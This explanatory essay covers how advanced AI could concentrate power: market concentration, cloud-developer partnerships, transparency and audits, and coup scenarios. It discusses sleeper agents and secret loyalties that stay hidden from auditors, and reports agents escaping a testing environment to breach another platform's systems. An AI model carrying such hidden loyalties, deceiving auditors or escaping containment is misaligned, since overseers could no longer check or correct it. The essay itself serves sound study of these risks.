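# Concentration of power through advanced AI: why markets may drive it and why transparency may not stop it

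## What concentrated power is and what transparency measures reveal

Concentration of power through advanced AI is the possibility that control of very capable AI will let a small group make decisions that bind everyone else, who can do little to check the group. That group might be the leaders of a company, a head of government and a few loyal officials, or the people who own most of the machines. The problem differs from the better-known worry that AI systems will act against human wishes, because it can arise even when the systems do exactly what their operators ask.

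Power is already unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. Those who worry about AI expect it to concentrate power enough to remove the checks that exist while power is spread this widely.

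Researchers define concentration of power differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines it broadly to include both the accumulation of power and resources by those who own or can use powerful AI, and the resulting inequality. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use a much narrower definition with three conditions: AI must enable a person or group to acquire power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment must become too entrenched for anyone to reverse. The ordinary meaning of the phrase lies between the two, since it requires more than great wealth but does not require permanence.

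### Power to act and power over people

The word "power" covers two ideas that political theorists try to keep separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces both. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone could carry out their will despite resistance, which is power over other people. Thomas Hobbes defined it more broadly as a person's present means to obtain some future good, which is power to get things done. For example, a laboratory that uses AI to design a vaccine in a week gains power to act without anyone having to obey it, while a ministry that uses the same AI to read every citizen's messages gains power over people.

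Philosophers dispute how the power to act relates to power over others. Some treat power over others as one capacity among many, that of imposing one's will, while others think the two concepts are too different to combine. For AI, the practical link between them matters more. Large undertakings have so far needed many willing people. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to persuade such a workforce that the project is good, or at least tolerable. If AI systems do the work, the leader can do more and has fewer people to persuade, so an increase in the power to act also removes a restraint on power over others. 80,000 Hours allows that existing laws and institutions might still limit the new capacity, so it takes a separate argument to show that more power to act would lead to more power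 over others.

In his later work, the political theorist Steven Lukes treats power as a potential that its holder may never use. A company or a president could therefore hold unchecked power for years without any visible abuse.

### Four sources of power

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann divides power by the kind of organisation that produces it and names four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

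| Source | What it rests on | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shared meaning, norms and rituals | A company tunes the chatbot that millions consult about politics so that it favours one party |
| Economic | Extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming the produce of nature | A developer dictates terms to industries that cannot run without its model |
| Military | Organised physical violence | A general commands drones that obey the general and ignore the law |
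| Political | Making rules and settling disputes within a territory | A president replaces officials who might refuse an unlawful order with AI agents that carry it out |

Mann's model separates military power from the power of the state, though many theorists would treat one as part of the other. Ralph Schroeder, in his *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann, calls this separation the most distinctive part of the model and a contentious one. G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, gives historical reasons for keeping it. The earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control every armed force on their territory, and armies have set out to conquer without orders from any state. Even an army under official control is usually separate from other state institutions, which is why generals can overthrow governments. That last reason applies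 directly to AI, since the people who control automated weapons may not be the people who hold office.

People can also use one source of power to gain another. Money can buy political influence, and soldiers can seize a parliament. But this takes effort, and Mann holds that no single source can determine the shape of a society alone. He also argues that scientists create great techniques of power and then usually place them at the service of others, as happened with nuclear power. If AI follows that precedent, the people who build the most capable systems may not be the ones who rule with them.

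Mann distinguishes authoritative power, which works through orders and conscious obedience, from diffused power, which spreads without anyone directing it. His main example of diffused power is the market, whose constraints people experience as impersonal, even natural. The philosopher Iris Marion Young similarly objected to the picture of domination as power held by a few. She argued that in modern industrial societies, power can be widely dispersed while oppression remains severe. Counting how many people or organizations control AI will therefore miss some of what matters.

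*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adapts Mann's scheme to AI in two ways. It separates control of knowledge from control of narrative, which gives five kinds of power, and it counts AI itself as a centre of power alongside states, enterprises and people. The second change shifts the subject away from concentrated power, where the concern is which people command the AI systems and remains even if those systems have no goals of their own.

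### Concentrated markets and concentrated political power

Market concentration is a narrower matter: how far the sales or supply in one market rest with a few firms. Economists and competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. They take each firm's market share in per cent, square it and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where s₁ is the share of the first firm and n is the number of firms. Four equal firms have 25 per cent each, so the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and many small rivals scores far higher than a market of equals with the same number of firms. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which, as Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*,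 points out, makes very different markets comparable.

US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000, and one split equally among six scores 1,667. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The merging firms may try to rebut this presumption. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it in 2010 and have since restored it.

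A high HHI means that market shares are concentrated, but a firm must take at least two further steps to gain political power. First, it must have market power, meaning that it can raise prices or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Concentration does not prove this. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that shares can also become concentrated because efficient firms are winning business, and that a figure for a badly drawn market may not reflect any real competition. Second, the firm must turn its market position into influence over the state. Even a monopolist pays taxes and answers to courts, and a legislature can break it up.

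There is still a reason to expect the second step. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a firm the means to acquire political influence and a motive to do so, since favorable rules protect its position. The two kinds of concentration can then reinforce each other. Political power can also concentrate without market concentration. A president could buy AI from a dozen competing developers, use it to automate the police and the civil service, and escape every check on the office while the HHI stayed low.

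*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### The layers of AI and the people who could gain

AI depends on a chain of markets, and a firm or country can be dominant in one and weak in the next. Refined minerals such as gallium and silicon go into chips. Cloud computing companies fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing capacity. Frontier developers use that capacity to train AI models at or near the best capability available. Other firms, and often the developers themselves, build applications such as coding assistants and customer-service agents on the models. Economists call the mineral end upstream and the application end downstream. A firm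 or country that controls an input nobody else can supply has leverage over everything downstream. Akimitsu finds the highest concentration well upstream of the models that attract most public attention.

Two practices weaken a developer's control of the model layer. One is releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot later withdraw them or watch how people use them. The other is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) observe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that ordinary access through an API, the interface by which customers' software sends queries to a model, can be enough for distillation, even if the stronger model's owner publishes nothing. Both practices spread capability but not chips or data centres, and a free model is of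 limited use to someone who cannot afford to run it at scale.

The people who might gain power are at different points along this chain or outside it. Company leaders have first use of their companies' best models, including unreleased ones. Heads of government already command police forces, regulators and armies. Military officials could control automated weapons directly. Owners of capital gain even without seeking influence if AI does work that people used to do for wages, because income then moves from workers to those who own the systems.

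*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists groups that could wrongly take control of military AI, including foreign enemies, staff at the companies that build the systems, and leaders already in office who carry out a "self-coup". Stead and Hobbs point out that company chiefs and heads of state have always relied on coalitions whose members could desert them. A company chief relies on a board and senior executives, and a head of state relies on generals and intelligence chiefs. Loyal AI systems could make these coalitions unnecessary.

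### What transparency can show

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, describe transparency as how visible and understandable the design, development and deployment of AI systems are to the people concerned. The three kinds of measures to increase it are technical tools for examining models, disclosure by developers, and access for outside auditors or officials. They differ in whether they reveal a model's properties or a company's conduct.

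Technical tools reveal properties of a model. The simplest are tests, in which an examiner gives a model tasks and records its behaviour. Interpretability tries to work out from a model's internal states what it computes and why. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one layer of a model's internal activity improved detection a great deal, and further layers added little. Deeper access was not always better for kinds of lie that were not in the training data. Such tools might one day expose a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or group. They cannot reveal who gives the model its instructions or what those people plan to do with it.

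Disclosure is information that a developer publishes or gives to an authority, such as safety policies, test results and incident reports. It can reveal a company's conduct only as far as the company's account is complete and true. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers, found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks but say little about their methods or the role of outsiders. The large developers scored in the middle, and the index suggests that such firms want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to earn a high one.

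The usefulness of transparency depends on who reads the information as well as who publishes it. In a survey of 400 people in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, 53 per cent of those who build AI products said that current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28 per cent of ordinary users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to consider who is best placed to use information before requiring its disclosure.

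Outside access can reveal facts about the model and, if it is deep enough, about the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators have often had days when they wanted weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole organisation, including its own use of its models (internal deployment). Only at the highest level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms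 such as addiction. The list does not name a developer's use of its own models to gain power, though "misuse" could be read to include it.

A recent case shows how far practice is from the upper levels. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's disclosure law did not require the company to report the breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside a test.

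Better tools and stronger laws could close many of these gaps, but all three kinds of measure would still miss some facts about power, such as what a leader intends and whether anyone can resist. Suppose a government announces that the AI agents running its police take orders from the president alone. Testers confirm that the agents obey, the developer publishes the contract, and auditors certify that the test results and contract are accurate. Nobody has hidden anything, yet the president commands the police without a check. This raises the question of whether power would still concentrate if everyone could see it happening.

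## The view that market forces concentrate AI in a few firms

Ordinary business could concentrate power in full view of everyone. On this view, competition drives out all but a few AI developers, although each developer is just trying to build a better product and stay solvent. Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the fullest economic version of this argument in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They wrote when developers were competing fiercely, but they argue that features of the technology could end that competition.

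### High fixed costs and low costs per use

A developer pays for a model in stages. Pre-training, which produces a general-purpose model from a huge body of text and other data, is expensive, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. After that, the developer pays for inference, the computing used to answer each request. Pre-training costs the same however many customers the model attracts, so the average cost per request falls as sales grow, which economists call an economy of scale.

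An illustrative example shows how much size can matter. Suppose that training a model costs $2 billion and that serving one unit of output costs $1. Then:

average cost per unit = ($2 billion ÷ units sold) + $1

A firm that sells 2 billion units has an average cost of $2, and a firm that sells 500 million has an average cost of $5. At a market price of $3, the large firm makes $2 billion and the small one loses $1 billion, even if their models are equally good.

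The small firm will keep selling at first, because it has already spent the $2 billion and each unit brings in $2 more than it costs to serve. But it earns only $1 billion this way, half the cost of training a successor. Unless investors cover the difference, the firm drops out when the next model is due.

With the same figures, a firm charging $3 must sell 1 billion units to break even, so if customers buy 4 billion units in total, the market has room for at most four firms. If the cost of training rises to $4 billion, each firm must sell 2 billion units and the market has room for at most two. Korinek and Vipra worry that rising training costs push the industry towards a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They add that demand is growing too. If demand in the example doubled along with the cost of training, four firms could still survive. Korinek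 and Vipra consider it unclear whether training costs or demand will rise faster. The outcome also depends on price, since rivals that undercut one another all need more sales to break even.

Training costs rose fast in the years before they wrote. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model. A US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected the figure to move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

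It is less certain that serving customers will stay cheap. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Only the training portion of that expense supports the argument from fixed costs, because serving costs rise with sales. Models that reason at length or work on a task for hours also use far more computing per request than a chatbot giving a short reply. Being large is less of an advantage when more of a developer's spending goes on serving customers.

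### Scope, data and talent

General-purpose models also bring economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together. The same model can edit prose, plan a holiday, find errors in code and answer questions about health. Suppose the large firm in the example sells 500 million units to each of four industries. Its average cost would be $2 per unit, compared with $5 for a specialist that trained its own model for one of those industries. The large firm must also fine-tune its model for each industry, but it can still undersell the specialist as long as fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training.

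The specialist can rent the generalist's model instead, but then depends on it. *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, notes that when OpenAI changed how software could connect to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Customers who have built a product around one model are slow to switch, even to a cheaper rival.

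Companies that already have a lot of data have an advantage. Developers have used much of the good text on the public internet, and website owners have begun to block them. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Google and Meta can train on what people post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, but a new company has no equivalent. Newcomers can partly replace the missing data with synthetic data, which models generate, but generating it takes computing power, which the largest companies also have in abundance.

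Skilled researchers are also scarce. They prefer employers with enough computing power to work on leading models, and they benefit from working alongside one another. A new entrant therefore has to hire people away from the leaders and pay a premium. In a document obtained by the FTC, one company wrote that only "a few groups in the world" understood how to train a large language model. The share of new AI PhDs who go into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 73 per cent in 2022, so fewer remain at universities to train new researchers.

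Korinek and Vipra compare the result with the early years of online platforms such as search engines and social networks. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be among the survivors. When the losses became unsustainable, one or a few platforms remained and began to earn monopoly profits. Economists say such a market has "tipped".

The comparison is imperfect, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge. Social networks tipped largely because people wanted to be where their friends were, whereas one ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up. Developers can learn from users' conversations, so a popular model may improve faster, but models improve mainly for other reasons. The economist Joshua Gans has also shown that extra data can help lagging firms more than leading ones if each batch adds much less than the one before. The argument for tipping in AI therefore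 has to rest mainly on economies of scale and scope and on customers' reluctance to switch.

Some start-ups have already given up competing alone. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for all three deals was the realisation that fewer and fewer firms could afford to keep competing.

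### Chip makers, cloud companies and developers

A company integrates vertically when it combines several stages of one supply chain, through ownership or close contracts. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its email and office software. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, also offers its own models. Amazon and Microsoft are designing chips for their data centres.

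When a chip maker, a cloud company and an AI developer are separate, each adds a profit margin, and the customer pays all three. A single owner can charge less and still earn more, so firms have a reason to integrate even without ill intent. But an integrated firm can also harm competition by refusing to supply its rivals or by charging them more, which economists call foreclosure. According to Brookings, three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. Those companies also develop AI models, so an independent developer may have to rent computing from its competitors.

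The FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, used its legal powers to obtain documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its report gives the sums that the press and the companies had made public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
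| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

A cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer spends much of the money on the same company's computing. The FTC's staff call this "circular spending". The cloud company gets a shareholding and a large customer, and it runs less risk than an ordinary investor. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself.

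Besides shares and sales, the cloud companies gained, to varying degrees, rights to the developers' technology, access to confidential financial figures and help in designing chips. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. One developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

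Companies outside the partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers had trouble getting computing power. In late 2023, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips on the major clouds, and one cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that wanted chips for short periods. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that such partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". But her staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they wrote that measuring the effect on competition would require information from other companies that they had not gathered.

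Since then, these partnerships have become less exclusive, while the sums involved have grown. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026 so that OpenAI could offer its models on other platforms. OpenAI added Google's cloud in October, making its models available on all three major US clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Microsoft is also free to compete directly with OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), and in June it released seven models of its own.

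Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In April it announced another $5 billion for Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to spend $4 billion over five years, so its minimum average spending has risen from $0.8 billion to $10 billion a year. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic but still depends heavily on OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion under its agreements with OpenAI, which was about 70 per cent of its AI revenue by one estimate.

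Developers' greater freedom to move between clouds weakens the argument about foreclosure, because a cloud provider has less power over a developer that can leave. This freedom helps a developer without a wealthy sponsor less, since it still has to find computing power in a market where the largest customers have made commitments years ahead. Amazon and Microsoft also now hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each would gain less than a sole backer if one developer defeated the other.

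Any power the cloud companies have over Anthropic comes from contracts and its need for computing, not from votes gained by investing. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing, the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly business partners, and the founders will jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters.

A developer that needs computing and a cloud company that wants a reliable customer both have good reason to sign a deal, whether or not they seek dominance, so the economic argument does not depend on intent. Some critics see the concentration as more deliberate. The AI Now Institute's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* describes mergers, acquisitions and circular spending as means by which the industry consolidates its power, which may be true of some deals.

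### How a lead of months could become a lead in capability

Economies of scale and vertical integration concentrate the market over years. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could separate a leader from its rivals much faster. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' makes quicker progress on its next model, which then helps it build the one after that.

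Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. She argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap in calendar time will become a much larger gap in capability. Today, a company three months behind loses few customers because of it. If research ran ten times as fast, for example, those three months would put its product as far behind as two and a half years would now.

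Research might also keep accelerating, and then the gap would keep widening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a toy model of this effect for whole economies. It describes the size of an economy at time t as

E(t) = exp(tⁿ)

where exp is the exponential function and n sets the kind of growth. When n is 1, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate. When n is greater than 1, the growth rate itself rises over time. Now let a leader follow the same curve as everyone else but be further along it by c units of time. The ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is

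R(t) = exp((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)

With a lead of c = 0.5 and n = 1, the exponent is always 0.5 and the ratio stays at 1.65. With n = 2, the exponent is t + 0.25, which increases without limit. The table also includes a case in which growth slows.

| Type of growth | Ratio at t = 1 | Ratio at t = 3 | Ratio at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (n = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Constant (n = 1) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
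| Accelerating (n = 2) | 3.5 | 26 | 191 |

In every row, the follower reaches the leader's present size exactly half a time unit later. This result depends on n being greater than 1. For AI research, this means each improvement must speed up further progress by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down. Korinek and Vipra attach a similar condition to their feedback loop, and Cotra writes that the outcome depends heavily on how fast AI advances during this period. She still sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems.

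The toy model also assumes that the lead in time stays constant. A follower could shorten it by distillation or by hiring the leader's researchers. The leader could lengthen it by keeping its best models for its own research, which is how Korinek and Vipra's loop would produce a monopoly. The figures also don't transfer directly from economies to AI, because there is no agreed unit in which one model could be 191 times as capable as another. But as with economies, a constant lead in time matters more and more if AI progress accelerates.

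Developers have a commercial reason to pursue automated research even if they do not want to dominate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. A company in that position may think the race is dangerous but see no safe way to leave it.

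### Why competition pushes out staff

The same pressure applies to the people who build AI. Researchers at leading developers earn very high salaries because so few people can do their work. Once a model can do that work, a company can run as many copies as its computing power allows, day and night.

People may also come to slow the work down. Suppose two developers have AI systems that can complete a round of experiments in two days. One company then waits eight more days for its staff to check the results and agree on the next step. The other lets its AI systems continue on their own and finishes five rounds in the time its rival needs for one. Executives at the slower company might value their colleagues' judgement, but investors would ask why the company was falling behind. The executives could hand the important decisions to AI systems without laying anyone off.

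Automation on this scale would remove the restraint that comes from needing willing staff. That restraint is now strong at AI developers, because dozens or even hundreds of people see some part of the work on a major model. If a chief executive ordered them to build a secret loyalty into the model, any of them could object, resign, or tell a regulator or a journalist. Their scarce skills protect them, since a company that drives out its best researchers loses them to a competitor.

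Boards, auditors and reporters would also learn less if the company's own software wrote the logs and incident reports, because much of what they know comes from employees. An automated company would be easier to take over as well. A government or a rival faction of managers that seizes a developer today still has to persuade the researchers to stay and work, but it would not need their cooperation if AI systems did their jobs.

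This can happen without anyone planning to escape scrutiny. An executive can replace staff with AI purely to save money, and a less scrupulous successor can then take over an organization with fewer staff to scrutinize them.

Staff numbers might fall slowly. If AI makes each researcher more productive, companies may at first want more researchers, particularly to judge results and choose what to work on. A developer could also use AI systems to audit its research and report misconduct, and these systems might be more thorough than people. But they would restrain the company's leaders only if someone other than those leaders controlled the systems' instructions.

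## The view that a small group could use AI to seize power

A company that replaces its staff with AI to save money also creates a workforce that someone could use to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group or even one person could do this, including in an established democracy. Davidson et al. think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

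In the scenarios that Davidson and colleagues find most plausible, a person first seeks much more modest power and only later tries to take over. Some such people would want personal glory or the victory of an ideology. Others might sincerely believe that leaving power to anyone else would lead to catastrophe. Davidson and colleagues do not say how common such people are.

### Why a coup has needed many people

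Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post from the research group EuroSafeAI, notes that scholars therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. A colonel who hears of a coup will want to join if most of the army is joining and to stay out if most of it is staying loyal. Each officer has to guess what the others will do.

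Plotters also need secrecy, which gets harder as their number grows. Suppose each of n plotters has an independent chance p of exposing the plot. Then:

chance that nobody exposes it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member of a plot independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, one with 10 members has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. That chance falls to 37 per cent with 100 members and to about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters influence one another, but a leader who needs fewer people runs less risk of betrayal.

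AI systems that reliably obeyed one leader would reduce both problems, because they would carry out orders no matter which side seemed likely to win. Davidson and colleagues are writing about AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. It would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots able to replace soldiers.

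Davidson and colleagues also estimate how many copies of such a system one company could run. The research group Epoch forecasts that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible.

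Even a million copies of an AI working day and night would do more than Amazon's whole workforce, which works in shifts. But AIs in a data centre can only do intellectual work. To take power by force, a leader would also need drones or robots, which someone has to manufacture and an army has to deploy.

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make coups easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. The two kinds of loyalty become dangerous only after governments and armies have given AI important work.

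### How an elected leader could dismantle checks

An AI workforce is singularly loyal if it puts one person's orders above everything else, including the law. A powerful head of government could demand this openly.

Rulers have good reason to want such a workforce. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that autocrats have always had to trade competence for loyalty. A general good enough to win wars is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators appoint loyal but mediocre people and their states govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI to avoid this tradeoff, either by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

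China has tried using AI to monitor its officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Those bureaucrats had leverage because the state still needed them, and replacing them with AI would remove that leverage. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has yet shown that it can run a state this way.

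An elected president could begin in the same way. Suppose the president first automates the offices that process benefits and permits, where AI saves money and few voters object, and then automates tax inspection and police intelligence. The president instructs the systems to examine political opponents most closely. A human inspector might have refused or called a newspaper, but the AI systems comply. Other systems write propaganda and search the constitution for weaknesses. When a court orders the government to stop, the systems continue to follow the president's orders. A general strike has little effect if AI can do the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues call the end of such a process an executive coup, which can happen without soldiers.

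In US law, the unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the entire executive branch. Even a president with that legal right has had to work through about two million civilian employees, who interpret orders, consult lawyers, delay and sometimes resign in public. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI eliminates those limits. If AI agents replaced these employees, a president could gain much more control without any change in the law, because the agents would carry out every order as written.

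AI agents could also restrain a president. An official who wants to keep their job may obey an unlawful order, but an agent firmly instructed to follow the law might refuse every time. As with AI auditors inside a company, the effect depends on who controls the agents' instructions.

### How secret loyalties could lead to a military coup

Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI systems, particularly if they have already replaced their employees with AI, so no colleagues are left to notice.

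*AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that announced the report, illustrates this with a fictional story. In 2030, the US government brings frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he orders his AI workforce to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test these systems rigorously, find nothing wrong and put them into drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders, which the generals cannot override.

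The story combines all three dangers. Reeves has a workforce that obeys him openly, robots that obey him secretly, and a technical lead so large that no outside organisation can check his work. The story also depends on several decisions the government could have made differently. For example, Congress could have funded more than one project, and the armed forces could have bought robots from several suppliers or kept more human soldiers. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but think competition could push armies to adopt them before adequate safeguards exist.

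Reeves might not need to control most of the armed forces. A few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

The technical evidence for secret loyalties is limited. Researchers have proved that a model can have a concealed purpose by building "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But nobody has demonstrated a loyalty that passes intact through many generations of models and stays hidden from auditors, as the one in the story would have to. Auditors would be least likely to detect such a loyalty in the situation that Davidson and colleagues fear most, where the developer's AI is far better than anything the auditors have.

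### How a company leader could bid for power

The chief executive of an AI company has no police force or army, but may be the first person able to use a superhuman AI system. If automated research turned a lead of a few months into a large lead in capability, as described in the previous section, the chief executive could restrict the best models to a handful of people and plausibly cite security as the reason.

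Such a leader could start with legal methods. The AI systems could plan lobbying campaigns, predict how legislators will vote and write persuasive messages for millions of people. Davidson and colleagues also describe two ways to gain military force. The company could develop new autonomous weapons without human engineers, who might report the project to the authorities. Or its AI systems could hack the robots and drones that the state's forces already use.

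Seizing power by building weapons or by hacking military systems would be difficult. Weapons factories are hard to hide and need materials, land and electricity. Hacking would work only if the armed forces had automated much of their fighting and defended their systems badly. A company leader might do better to support a politician and supply the AI for an executive coup, because the state would then protect the company.

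Someone who took power with AI might be harder to remove than any earlier dictator, since loyal AI could replace even the ruler's closest supporters. AI systems could also keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. Davidson and colleagues think that someone who staged a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually control the rest of the world.

### An estimate of the risk

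*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by an author who signs as nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points.

The 23 per cent figure is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubting either assumption lowers the estimate. For example, a reader who gives superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it does, would put the chance of this kind of outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 × 23 per cent, or about 9 per cent. People might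 also seize power with AI that was not fully aligned, which would add to the total.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. It combines nonplus's intuitive judgements with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitive judgements, and the ranges around the estimates are wide. The number is best read as the considered opinion of one person who has thought about the routes in detail, and the ranking of those routes is more useful than the total.

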